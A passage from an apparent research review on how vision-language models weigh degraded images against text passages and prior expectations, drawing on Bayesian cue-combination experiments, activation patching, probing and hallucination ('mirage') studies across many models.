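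As in the human studies, the criterion alone does not show whether a leaning towards "speech" comes from expectation or habit. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala did not vary Whisper's prior probability of speech, so their results cannot separate the two.

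## How models weigh a degraded image against text and expectation

Asking a model about a missing picture reveals its prior, but not how it combines that prior with weak evidence. To find out, researchers have to vary the quality of the evidence in steps and measure how much the answers change. Psychologists developed such experiments to study the human senses, and recent studies of VLMs borrow their methods.

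When two senses disagree, one often seems to take over. A ventriloquist's audience hears the voice coming from the puppet because that is where the mouth moves. Researchers first explained such effects as one sense dominating another, but when they later degraded what people saw, the other senses gained influence. Ernst and Banks (2002), for sight and touch, and Alais and Burr (2004), for sight and hearing, explained this with the precision-weighted average from the fog example, with a second sense in place of the prior.

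People follow this rule only approximately. Barua and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied too much on vision, and others in which listeners differed in how they weighted sound against sight. Psychologists added weights to the Bayesian model to describe these biases, and Barua and colleagues do the same for VLMs.

### A passage that contradicts the picture

Their experiment pairs each image with a short passage that supports a different answer. In one case, the photograph shows a skier on Fischer skis, but the passage says the brand name on the side is Rossignol. The researchers assembled 2,765 of these conflicting pairs from three benchmarks: 1,000 about scanned documents (DocVQA), 1,000 about everyday photographs (VQAv2) and 765 about real-world scenes (RealworldQA).

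They then degraded both sources at six levels. They resized the images to a similar number of pixels and blurred them with a radius of 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels. In the passages, they replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the words with random ones. Combining the image and text levels gives 36 versions of each conflict.

The researchers ran the test on four small open-weight VLMs: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma 3 4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. For each version, they compared the log-probabilities each model assigned to the two answers, averaged over the tokens in each answer so that length gave neither an advantage.

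Blurring the image moved the models gradually towards the text's answer, and scrambling the passage moved them towards the image's. This agrees with *When Modalities Conflict* (2025), where Zhang and colleagues found that a model's preference depends on both a built-in leaning and how uncertain it is about each source. How quickly the preference moved depended on the material. With documents, a blur of only 2 pixels switched Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the text's, probably because it makes small print illegible.

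A gradual shift does not reveal the rule behind it. A model that simply followed whichever source it was surer about would also shift gradually when averaged over many questions. To distinguish the possibilities, Barua and colleagues worked out what a Bayesian observer would do. If text and image provide independent evidence about the answer, the log Bayes factor for the two together splits into two parts (positive numbers favour the text's answer here):

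log-odds with both = prior + text evidence + image evidence

The researchers can measure each part by leaving something out. The question alone gives the prior. The question with the passage gives the prior plus the text evidence, so subtracting the prior leaves the text evidence, and the same subtraction works for the image. (Simply adding the two single-source results would count the prior twice.) The last step allows for bias by giving each source an integration weight:

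log-odds with both = prior + β_T × text evidence + β_V × image evidence

A weight of one means that a source moves the answer as much in combination with other sources as it does alone. The baseline is the model's own response to the source alone, which already includes any overconfidence. A model that is far too confident about blurred images could therefore still have a weight of exactly one.

### Testing the sum against other rules

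Barua and colleagues estimated the two weights for each model and benchmark using only the 11 versions in which at most one source was degraded. They then predicted the log-odds for the other 25 versions, in which both were degraded, on questions they had not used for fitting. The table shows R², the share of variation in log-odds that the predictions explain, averaged over the three benchmarks.

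| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma 3 4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the source with the stronger preference | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add both, with weights of one | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add both, with fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| The same, plus an interaction between text and image | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Fitted weights, plus a free weight on the prior and a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

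The first rule fits worst, so the models seem to blend the sources instead of choosing one. Weights of one do clearly worse than fitted weights, so the models are not calibrated in the formula's sense. An interaction term, which would let the passage's influence depend on how strongly the image favours an answer, adds almost nothing to the fit. This supports the assumption that the two contributions add up. The fit is weakest for Gemma 3, with about 30% of the variation unexplained.

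When the researchers also let the weight on the prior vary, the estimate was close to one for three of the models, as Bayes' rule requires. For Qwen3.5-4B it was between 0.53 and 0.66, so this model's initial preference counted for less once it had evidence.

The weights also carried over to other kinds of damage. In a second grid, the researchers blacked out random pixels instead of blurring the images, and weakened the passages by rewriting them instead of scrambling words. The Rossignol passage, for example, went from a "clearly visible" brand name to partial lettering, and finally to a skier passing some red gates. The researchers measured the evidence from these new inputs, then used the old weights to predict the combined answers. The predictions had an R² between 0.68 and 0.85, within about 0.02 of the R² from newly fitted weights.

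In predictive processing, the brain weights each signal by its estimated precision. In these VLMs, one fixed weight per source fits the results well for both sharp and blurred images, so the fit gives no evidence that the models separately estimate how reliable the image is. A blurred image could lose influence only because the encoder extracts less from it.

Additivity may also have a mundane explanation. A language model's scores for possible next tokens are largely sums of contributions from its components, and the log-odds of two answers are the difference between their scores. If the contributions from text and image do not interfere with each other, they would add up in log-odds even if the model does not represent probabilities. Attention can mix the two sources at every layer, so additivity was not guaranteed, but it does not require circuits like those proposed for the brain.

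The log-odds measure is an approximation, since users read answers, not log-probabilities. Barua and colleagues therefore also had the models reason and then choose between the two answers, presented as lettered options. Excluding cases where the order of the options changed the choice, the models' choices matched the sign of the log-odds 75 to 82% of the time. Agreement was 82 to 94% when the log-odds were strongest.

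### Following the text while giving images more weight

Deng and colleagues (2025) described VLMs as having "blind faith in text", while other researchers found models that favoured images. The formula could reconcile these reports, because a model can favour a source either because the source supplies strong evidence or because the model gives it a high weight.

Qwen3.5-4B illustrates the difference. Its weight on images is higher than its weight on text for all three benchmarks. The table multiplies its average evidence on undamaged inputs by its fitted weights, then adds the average prior:

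| Benchmark | Text evidence × weight | Image evidence × weight | Prior | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 4.36 × 0.54 = 2.36 | −3.03 × 0.82 = −2.48 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| VQAv2 | 6.13 × 0.43 = 2.61 | −3.01 × 0.76 = −2.28 | −0.15 | 0.18 |
| RealworldQA | 4.77 × 0.48 = 2.27 | −1.65 × 0.71 = −1.17 | −0.10 | 1.00 |

(The products use unrounded weights.)

The model gives images more weight than text, but on RealworldQA the text evidence is almost three times as strong as the image evidence. The model therefore still favors the text's answer, with log-odds of 1.00, or a 73% preference. With both weights equal to one, the preference would have been 95%. Someone who saw only the model's choices might wrongly conclude that it gives text more weight. On DocVQA, the text and image evidence almost cancel out.

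Text evidence was stronger than image evidence for every model on every benchmark, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.8. The passages state their answer outright, whereas a model has to interpret an image and sometimes misreads it. On RealworldQA conflicts, Qwen3.5-4B preferred the image's answer in 80% of cases when shown only the image, and the text's answer in 96% when shown only the passage. Some of the apparent underweighting of images therefore comes from errors in reading them.

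Some models are biased towards text. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave text about 1.4 times the weight of images on two benchmarks, although this bias shrank when the researchers fitted averages instead of individual questions. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B weighted the two about equally, and Gemma 3 12B gave images slightly more weight than text.

Almost all the weights fitted to individual questions are below one, which could mean that the models discount both sources. Random error in the measured evidence would also lower the weights, because it weakens the apparent link between evidence and answers. Fitting to averages reduces this error, and in those fits Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash have weights near one for images but only 0.55 to 0.74 for text. Their bias therefore looks more like discounting text than trusting images too much.

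Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) found that models increasingly favour images as the text of a query becomes more complex. The complex text may supply weaker evidence, or the models may give it less weight. The same decomposition could show which, by measuring the evidence from each source separately.

### The model's own expectation as the opponent

The prior played only a small part in these conflicts. It was close to zero on average, and Barua and colleagues did not vary it. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) studied the case closer to hallucination, in which the image competes with what the model already expects.

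Their main test uses images made to defy common sense. One shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, and the model has to complete a statement about what sits there. Without the image, it answers "parrot". For each of 11 open models, a conflict counted only if the model gave the expected answer without the image, which left roughly 400 of the 500 conflicts. With a clear image, the models preferred the image's answer in 64 to 82% of these cases, and the prior overrode the image in the rest.

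The researchers blurred the images or added noise in five steps each. They also measured the text-only margin for each conflict, which here is the strength of the model's preference for the expected answer. They then fitted this regression to each model's choices:

log-odds of choosing the image's answer = a × ln(clarity) − b × expectation + c

For blur, clarity is 1 / (1 + radius²), so it is 1 for an undamaged image and 1/65 at a radius of 8 pixels. Expectation is the text-only margin minus its median. The coefficients a and b measure how much clarity and expectation matter, and c is a constant.

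Clarity had a reliable effect in all 11 models, with coefficient a between 0.11 and 0.33. Expectation had a reliable effect in ten of the 11, with coefficient b between 0.14 and 0.24. In the exception, Gemma 3 12B, b was 0.09 and its confidence interval included zero. The researchers also tested ten models on a second set of conflicts, and both coefficients were positive in all ten.

For the older model LLaVA-1.5, a is 0.31 and b is 0.22. With a clear image it chose the image's answer 73.4% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1.01. A blur of 8 pixels should change this by 0.31 × ln(1/65) = −1.29, to −0.28, or 43%. The same calculation for each level of blur gives:

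| Blur radius (pixels) | Predicted choice of the image's answer | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% (starting point) | 73% |
| 1 | 69% | 73% |
| 2 | 63% | 71% |
| 3 | 57% | 67% |
| 5 | 50% | 55% |
| 8 | 43% | 36% |

The formula predicts the direction of the effect correctly, but slight blur does less harm than it predicts and heavy blur does more. Vankadaru and DuTell likewise found that blur radius predicted choices slightly better than the logarithm of clarity. Their "clarity" is a convenient scale for damage to the image, not a measure of how precise the information reaching the model is.

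Expectation works the same way. If LLaVA-1.5's text-only margin for an item is 2 nats above the median, the log-odds fall by 0.44, which would lower the 73% to 64%. Because b is not an integration weight, this fall need not match the 2 that Bayes' rule might seem to require. The images differ greatly in how strongly they support their answers, and the regression treats these unmeasured differences as noise, which shrinks b. When the researchers instead predicted the size of the model's preference with the image present, each extra nat of text-only margin changed it by 0.57 to 0.88 nats, depending on the model. For seven of ten models, this was reliably below the one-for-one change expected if the image added a fixed amount.

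As with text and image, the effects of clarity and expectation mostly add in log-odds. Letting the effect of damage vary with the strength of the expectation did not improve predictions on new conflicts. In the seven fits where the researchers damaged images at a fixed input size, the strongest blur made models 20 to 48 percentage points less likely to choose the image's answer, whether their expectations were weak, medium or strong. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, as in the banana example.

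### Changing the expectation

Comparing different conflicts cannot prove that expectation causes the override, because items with strong expectations may differ in other ways. Vankadaru and DuTell therefore changed the expectation for the same item by adding a sentence to the prompts of three LLaVA-family models. The sentence either stated the usual answer ("Normally, ...") or warned that the image showed something unusual.

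With the warning, the models chose the image's answer slightly more often, between 76 and 79% of the time, up from about 74%. Stating the usual answer lowered this to between 16 and 19%. The measured change in the text-only margin roughly explained the warning's effect in two of the three models, but it fell far short of explaining the effect of stating the usual answer. In LLaVA-NeXT, the new margin predicted a drop of 13 percentage points, but the actual drop was 54.

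A sentence that names an answer apparently both strengthens the prior and acts as evidence itself, like the passages in the conflicts that Barua and colleagues studied. Using prompts to manipulate a model's prior therefore risks accidentally adding a second source of evidence.

The models' expectations partly reflect how often phrases appear in text. Vankadaru and DuTell searched 2.6 trillion tokens of text, mostly from the web, and counted how often the words leading up to each answer appeared with the expected answer and with the answer the image supports. The ratio of the two counts correlated with the text-only margin at 0.50 to 0.54 across five models. The correlation was much weaker for conflicts about object colours, so the frequency of exact phrases only partly explains the expectations.

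### Blur that never reaches the model

Blurring a large photograph may have little effect on a model that shrinks it before processing it. LLaVA-1.5 and BakLLaVA reduce every image to 336 pixels across, and InstructBLIP reduces it to 224. When Vankadaru and DuTell applied blur and noise to the full-size images, the clarity coefficients for these three models were 0.06, 0.07 and −0.01. When they resized the images before applying the same blur and noise, the coefficients rose to 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33.

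LLaVA-1.5 still chose the image's answer 68% of the time when the researchers applied an 8-pixel blur to the full-size image, compared with 36% when they applied it at the model's input size. Blurring the full-size image hardly changed the evidence, so the 68% result could be mistaken for a sign that the model ignores the quality of its evidence. The same problem affects any comparison between models with different input sizes.

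### Why one formula predicts so much better than the other

Barua and colleagues' formula explains most of the variation in their models' log-odds. On new conflicts, Vankadaru and DuTell's regression explains only 3 to 10% of the *deviance*, a counterpart of variance for yes/no outcomes. Given one conflict in which the model chose the image's answer and one in which it did not, the regression ranks them correctly 60 to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

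The main reason is probably how each study measures the evidence. Barua and colleagues measure how strongly each image influences each model at each level of blur. Vankadaru and DuTell assign the same clarity to every image with the same blur radius. An eagle that fills the frame and a small object in a corner count as equally clear, although the eagle may remain recognisable under much heavier blur.

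Measuring each source of evidence separately is harder when the image competes with an expectation instead of a text passage. A researcher can remove a passage to see what the model answers from the image alone, but the model's prior can't be removed, so any answer given with the image already combines the two. Subtracting the text-only margin from that answer's margin would give a number for the image evidence, but this wouldn't test anything, because adding the number back would always reproduce the original result.

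An outside measure avoids this circularity. Vankadaru and DuTell used the image encoder CLIP to score how well the object in each image matched the two candidate answers, but this did not improve the predictions. At the heaviest blur, CLIP's preference for the answer that matched the image kept 75% of its strength, while the nominal clarity had fallen to under 2%, so the two measures give very different estimates of how much evidence is lost. CLIP may also extract different information from an image than a whole VLM does.

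The studies also predict different outcomes. One predicts a choice between two answers, which contains less information than the log-odds the other predicts, and the two percentages are not on the same scale. That difference is just part of the explanation, because the text-only margin accounted for only 9 to 29% of the variation even in the size of the models' preferences, as opposed to their choices. Barua and colleagues' conflicts also cover a wider range of damage, up to an unreadable passage and a blur of 32 pixels, which gives a good formula more variation to explain.

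Other edits confirm that the evidence is concentrated in the object that contradicts the expectation. On images with the strongest blur, restoring only that object made nine models 10 to 35 percentage points more likely to choose the answer the image supports, while restoring an equal area elsewhere changed little. On undamaged images, sharpening the object or raising its contrast did not help any of the nine models, although the researchers had predicted that it would. Models therefore sometimes follow the prior even when the image is clear, and the cause in those cases must lie in how the model uses the image. The researchers' experiments on attention heads support this.

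### Three frontier models

The open models are small and some are several years old. In November 2026, Vankadaru and DuTell ran a shorter version of the test on commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The percentages show how often each model chose the image's answer, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Clear image | Blur of 8 pixels | Clarity coefficient a | Expectation coefficient b |
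|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 76% | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.36) | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.23) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92% | 84% | 0.18 (0.08 to 0.27) | 0.07 (−0.07 to 0.20) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95% | 91% | 0.18 (0.09 to 0.28) | 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.26) |

All three were less swayed by expectation than any of the open models, but they chose the answer shown in the image less often as the image got worse. Their drops are not directly comparable with LLaVA-1.5's, because they received images of up to 1,024 pixels and the same blur radius removed less detail.

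The effect of expectation is much less certain. The companies' interfaces do not return usable log-odds for the text-only question, so the researchers substituted the open models' average text-only margin, which may not match a frontier model's expectations. For Gemini 4 Argon, they could also calculate a margin from the model's own token probabilities. Using that margin, b was slightly negative (−0.05) and indistinguishable from zero. The test shows that frontier models respond to image quality, but it does not show that the strength of their own expectations predicts when they override the image.

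### Estimating lengths and distances

In all these experiments the models choose between two answers. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) instead asked nine models to estimate quantities, to test the other form of Bayes' rule, the precision-weighted average. The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio between the lengths of two lines, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. For the first three tasks, they received an image, a text version (such as a line drawn with keyboard characters), or both.

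People who make a series of such estimates shift their answers towards the middle of the range they have seen, as the weighted average predicts when each observation is noisy. Some of the models, including Llama 4 Maverick, did the same. But this is weak evidence for Bayesian inference, because a crude rule that moves every answer towards a typical value would produce the same pattern.

Ma and colleagues therefore checked whether models gave the prior more weight when they should. They made five changes that ought to raise this weight, including blurring the images and providing a longer history of earlier trials. For each change in each of the three tasks with images, a model gained a point if the weight rose or stayed the same and lost one if it fell, for a total between −15 and 15. GPT-5 Mini scored about 12 and Llama 4 Maverick about 11, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored less than 1.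 The scoring is lenient because an unchanged weight earns a point. One of the five changes also told the model to behave like a Bayesian observer, so the score partly reflects how models respond to that instruction.

Moving in the right direction is easier than moving by the right amount, as GPT-5 Mini shows. On the winding-path task, its typical error was 1% of what a constant guess would produce when it had the text, and 20% when it had the image. If these errors are independent and have no systematic bias, the best weight for the image is:

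(1/0.20²) / (1/0.20² + 1/0.01²) = 25 / 10,025 ≈ 0.25%

With both sources available, GPT-5 Mini should have nearly ignored the poor image because the other source was almost perfect. The image still influenced its answers, and the model combined the two sources less efficiently than its overall accuracy would suggest. This interference from a poor image is the reverse of prior override. It also shows that the model with the highest score for adjusting how much weight it gives each source could still be far from optimal.

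Llama 4 Maverick departed from the rule in the other direction. Given both text and image, it made smaller errors than the best weighted average of its answers to each alone. It could do this without outperforming Bayes' rule, because the weighted average is the best way to combine two finished estimates, whereas a model that receives both sources at once can use details of one to interpret the other. Ma and colleagues found that a flexible non-linear method predicted the model's combined answers better than any weighted average did. Simple addition therefore doesn't fully describe how this model combined text and image on these tasks, although it worked well for the choices between conflicting answers.

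## Where inside a model the image loses to the prior

A model that calls a blue banana yellow may never have encoded the colour, or it may have encoded the colour and still answered from its prior. In the log-odds sum, the image supplied almost no evidence in the first case, while in the second the evidence was available but was given too little weight. Both failures produce the same answer, but in an open-weight model researchers can distinguish them by reading and changing the activations.

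### Whether the colour gets through

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed ten VLMs pictures of 493 objects in unusual colours. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of activations, to identify the colour. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored above 0.86 a tenth of the way through every network and above 0.99 by the middle. The probes' confidence was about the same whether the model went on to give the colour in the picture or the object's usual colour.

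The researchers also report that models with a larger gap between the two answers' scores at the final layer followed the image more often (a rank correlation of 0.85 across seven models). These two measures are close to the same thing, because the final scores determine the answer.

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what visual information three VLMs retain in their last layer. They trained an image generator to reconstruct ordinary photographs from that layer's activations at the image tokens, then gave it activations from pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. Annotators found that 93 to 98% of the reconstructions showed the wrong number of legs, although the VLMs themselves answered correctly on almost none of these pictures. The generator had never trained on such animals, so the abnormal leg counts must have come from the activations.

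Neither result shows that the model uses what it has encoded. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether one object was above or below another. A probe recovered the correct answer 94% of the time, but the model gave it only 59% of the time. Amplifying the relevant direction in the activations raised the model's accuracy to 79%. However, the model tended to answer "above" whatever the picture showed. When the researchers replaced every photograph with a grey rectangle, it still scored 60%, and amplification helped almost as much (19 points instead of 21), so the gain is weak evidence that amplification made the model use the visual information it had encoded.

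That leaning cannot explain the probe's 94%, because "above" was correct for only about 31% of the questions. The probe must have used something that varies between questions, perhaps the names of the objects. This objection is weaker for blue bananas, because an object's name gives little clue to an unnatural colour. Still, researchers have to change the encoded evidence to find out whether it affects an answer.

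### Following the evidence with activation patching

Each layer of a VLM has activations for every position in the sequence, from the image tokens and the words of the prompt to the last position, where the model produces its answer. *Activation patching* copies some of these activations from one run of the model into another. Vankadaru and DuTell used it on the same kind of conflict as the pirate with an eagle on his shoulder:

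1. Run the model on the original image and record the log-odds of the image's answer against the expected one.
2. Run it on a greyscale copy, which contains less evidence and so lowers the log-odds, and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original again, but overwrite the activations at chosen positions and layers with the saved ones.
4. Calculate how much of the drop in log-odds the overwriting reproduces.

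If the log-odds are 2.0 for the original, 1.0 for the greyscale copy and 1.3 for the patched run, the patch reproduces 70% of the drop. That much of the effect must pass through the patched positions at those layers. The results for LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 layers, show the evidence moving:

| Layers patched | Image positions | Other prompt positions | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
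| 8–11 | 99% | 4% | 1% |
| 12–15 | 93% | 11% | 11% |
| 16–19 | 79% | 13% | 32% |
| 20–23 | 45% | 9% | 71% |
| 24–27 | 19% | 4% | 88% |
| 28–31 | 7% | 3% | 98% |

(Rows can add up to more than 100% because, during the move, the same evidence is recoverable from more than one place.)

The two curves have to cross somewhere, because the picture enters at the image positions and the answer comes from the last position. The experiment's contribution is the location of that crossing, which is between 53% and 74% of the way through the network in all 11 models, earliest in Llama 3.2 and latest in Fuyu.

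The depth at which the curves cross also depends on the comparison. For eight models, Vankadaru and DuTell replaced the greyscale copy with a different picture of the same scene, one that showed what the model expected. The curves then crossed later in every model, at up to 82% of its depth. The route the effect took also differed between models. In Gemma 3 12B, up to 60% of the effect passed through the words of the question, compared with 4% in Fuyu.

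This movement explains why patching seemed to fail in Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' experiments. They copied activations from a run on a yellow banana into a run on a blue one. Overwriting only the last position changed at most 1% of answers from the image's colour to the usual one, while overwriting every position changed 60 to 84%. They patched near the depth where the image's answer first overtakes the expected one, which is around layer 13 in LLaVA-1.5. At that layer, most of the evidence is still at the image positions, as the table shows. However, the copied activations came from a picture of a yellow banana, so the changed answers show the model following substituted evidence, not reverting to its prior.

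Vankadaru and DuTell repeated their analysis on pictures that agreed with the model's expectation. In all nine models they compared, the crossing fell in the same eighth of the network as for conflicting pictures, or in the next one. They found no separate pathway for conflicts, so a model overrides an image along the same pathway it normally uses to read one. This is expected if the model simply adds evidence and expectation, as its log-odds suggest.

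### Reading the answer before it appears

If the evidence has reached the answer position by the middle of the network, the eventual answer should be partly predictable there. Vankadaru and DuTell took the activations at that position, applied the weights that normally convert the final layer into scores for the two answers, and used the difference as a *readout*. It needs no training. The table shows how often the readout correctly ranks a case in which the image won above one in which the prior won, with 50% for guessing:

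| Model | Depth of crossing | Readout at 62.5% of depth | Readout at 75% of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 55% | 89% | 93% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58% | 83% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59% | 82% | 93% |
| LFM2-VL-3B | 66% | 63% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73% | 58% | 57% |
| Fuyu-8B | 74% | 54% | 72% |

The readout is generally poor in models where the evidence arrives late, and in Qwen2.5-VL it is still barely better than guessing three quarters of the way through the layers. A monitor built on one model's middle layers could therefore fail on another. Even where the readout works, it reflects the running total of prior and evidence and doesn't show how much came from the image, which a measure of precision would need.

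### Removing evidence and strengthening it

To find which attention heads carry evidence from the image into the answer, Vankadaru and DuTell used half of the conflicts to rank heads by how much each one favoured the answer that matched the image. On the other half, they replaced the outputs of the top 20 heads with their averages. In seven of the eight architectures, this *ablation* reversed 4 to 25% of the cases in which the model's answer had matched the image, compared with at most 6.5% for random heads from the same layers. In Gemma 3 12B it reversed fewer than 2%.

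They then tripled how far the top heads' outputs were from their averages. This recovered 12 to 33% of the cases in which the prior had overridden the image. On a second set of conflicts, amplifying these heads worked better than amplifying random ones in only five of nine models. It also lost more of the answers that had followed the image than the researchers' limit allowed.

Vankadaru and DuTell conclude that it is much easier to remove an image's influence than to restore it. The two ranges for the heads do not support this on their own, since the recovery rate is if anything higher. The contrast is clearer in an experiment on three LLaVA models, in which the researchers deleted 256 directions that held most of the variation in the image tokens' activations. This reversed 34 to 42% of the answers that had followed the image, but only 3 to 5% of those that had followed the prior. Only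 five of 11 models with other architectures met the researchers' criteria for this pattern.

This asymmetry arises partly because the researchers kept only conflicts where the model gives the expected answer without the image. Deleting evidence should therefore lead back to that answer.

The edits that should have helped the image but failed are more informative. Restoring a blurred object helped but sharpening a clear one did not, and changing the object's size had a similarly one-sided effect. Shrinking the object to half its size lowered the log-odds of the image's answer by 0.6 to 1.1 in the four models tested, but enlarging it by half did not raise them in any of the three LLaVA models. Cropping a clear picture to the object corrected some answers where the prior had won, but it lost more answers that had followed the image, so eight of nine models followed the image less often overall.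 Apparently, the object's evidence in a clear picture already reaches the answer, and more pixels add nothing.

Changing the activations directly does slightly better. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues took the average difference in activations between unusual and ordinary pictures and added it at every position. This raised the share of answers that matched the image by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points at the best layer for each of three models. A more selective version raised it by up to 3.8 points. In InternVL2, both methods worked when applied an eighth of the way through the network but had almost no effect at the layer where the answer that matches the image overtakes the expected one, so the layer where a decision becomes visible is not necessarily the best place to change it.

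### Whether anything acts as a precision weight

An internal precision weight would have to control how much the image counts and fall when the image becomes less reliable. The heads that Vankadaru and DuTell found partly meet the first condition, since amplifying them gives the image more influence. But the researchers amplified the heads themselves, and their experiment does not show that the model weakens them when the picture is blurred.

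Friston and Parr mention the idea that attention itself estimates precision. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) makes this harder to maintain for VLMs. The researchers showed five models pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. The models often gave the colour in the picture instead, and answered correctly for only 18 to 56% of the pictures. The researchers then studied the cases in which a model could correctly report either colour, depending on the question, and classed 2.5 to 4.8% of the attention heads as influential. Ablating the influential heads that promoted the requested answer switched 68 to 96% of the "usual colour" answers to the colour in the picture, but changed at most 7.5% of the answers about what the picture showed.

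Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models follow the image by default and need extra processing to answer from the prior. This is compatible with prior override, because models also follow the image in most of the conflicts that Vankadaru and DuTell studied. But the heads may respond more to the word "usually" than to a conflict between evidence and expectation. When the researchers identified heads by changing the picture instead of the question, ablating those heads reversed up to 41% of the answers about the picture.

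In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the influential heads moved about a fifth of their attention away from the image when the question asked for the usual colour. In PaliGemma, the corresponding heads hardly moved their attention, yet ablating them had just as strong an effect. A head can extract different information while its share of attention on the image stays the same, so that share does not reliably measure how much the image influences the answer.

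The closest candidate is a single direction in the activations that Li and colleagues describe as a knob. They trained models to obey two instructions, one to consider only the image and one to ignore it, and then learned which direction at the last position separated the two. If u is that direction (a vector of length one) and h is the activation, they set the model's reliance on the image with:

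new h = h − (u · h)u + cu

The first two terms remove h's component along u, and the last adds a chosen amount c in that direction. One value of c makes the model answer from the image and another makes it answer from the prior, without any instruction in the prompt. The original models followed both instructions too rarely for the researchers to find the direction in them, but a direction found in the retrained models also worked in the originals.

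This direction resembles an integration weight that a researcher can set by hand. Whether it is also a precision weight depends on what sets it during normal use, and its training doesn't settle that, because the researchers trained it to separate two instructions, not sharp pictures from blurred ones. One test would be to measure the activation along this direction as a picture gets blurrier. If the activation moved towards the value that favours the prior, and resetting it restored the blurred picture's influence, the model would have something close to the gain control in predictive processing. For now, the fixed weights in Barua and colleagues' formula favour the simpler explanation that a blurred picture just supplies less evidence.

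### What probes reveal about mirages

A model's answer shows whether it followed the image or the prior, but only when the two conflict. To cover cases where they agree, *Mirage Probes* searches the activations of two models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, for signs that the model ignored the image.

The researchers labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between word counts). They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model said it could not see one or was unsure. They left out the remaining cases. To prevent the label from being predictable from the question's wording, they had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times and looked for pairs of near-identical questions about the same image that received opposite labels.

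The table shows how accurately three classifiers trained on these pairs predicted the label. The result for Ovis comes first, then the result for Qwen. Guessing would give 50%.

| Classifier | VQA-RAD (radiology) | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | MedXpertQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the response only | 62%, 59% | 58%, 55% | 67%, 45% |
| Linear probe, image present | 75%, 72% | 65%, 58% | 68%, 57% |
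| Linear probe on the change caused by the image | 97%, 96% | 91%, 79% | 71%, 76% |

The probes on activations with the image present do better than the words alone, though sometimes only slightly, and the samples are small (18 for Ovis on MedXpertQA). The impressive result in the last row comes from a probe on the difference between activations with and without the image. The researchers also defined the label by comparing the model's responses with and without the image, so this probe may partly detect that the two responses differ.

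The paper proposes that mirages come in two forms. In one, the model answers from clues in the text. In the other, it forms a *spurious image*, an internal representation of visual content that was never there, and answers from that. To estimate how much the text helps, the researchers define the Prior Harnessing Index (PHI):

PHI = log P(correct answer, given the question) − log P(correct answer, given only "What is the answer?")

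For Ovis, the average PHI is 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question makes the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable. The average is 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the question makes the correct answer about a third less probable. Mirage-like responses on VQA-RAD were more common when PHI was low (a correlation of −0.36). The researchers think the model was relying on spurious images there, since the text helped so little.

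But PHI measures only whether the text points to the *correct* answer. A model with a strong text-based preference for a wrong answer would also have a low PHI, without any spurious image. The text-only margin would reveal such a preference. The researchers also separated questions that a person could answer without the picture from those that need it. If each group had its own mechanism, this might have made the probes more accurate, but it did not.

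*Mirage Probes* presents the split as a hypothesis, and no causal test supports it. Such a test would remove or patch the activations that supposedly hold the spurious image and check whether the answer changes. The labels are also only a proxy.

### Correct observations followed by the expected answer

Researchers can also test perception and decision separately by asking the model more questions. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five VLMs captions with a missing word, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." In the photograph the women play soccer and the men play volleyball, but the caption alone suggests volleyball. The researchers also asked whether soccer was being played, who was playing which game, and whether the women were playing volleyball.

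When Gemma 3 4B kept its wrong text-only guess, it still correctly answered "yes" to questions about the right activity or object in 93% of cases and about the right relationships in 88%. It correctly answered "no" to the misleading alternatives in only 16%. A general tendency to say "yes", known in signal detection theory as a liberal criterion, would produce the same pattern, so these results don't establish that the model perceived the image well and then made a bad decision.

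The cases in which a model answered every one of these questions correctly are better evidence. Even then, it sometimes filled in the wrong word. The errors were somewhat more common when the caption alone favoured the model's text-only guess over the correct word by at least 99 to 1:

| Model | Correct word, weaker prior | Correct word, very strong prior |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.3% | 95.6% |
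| Gemma 3 12B | 94.1% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.7% | 91.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 97.7% | 89.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 92.6% | 90.5% |

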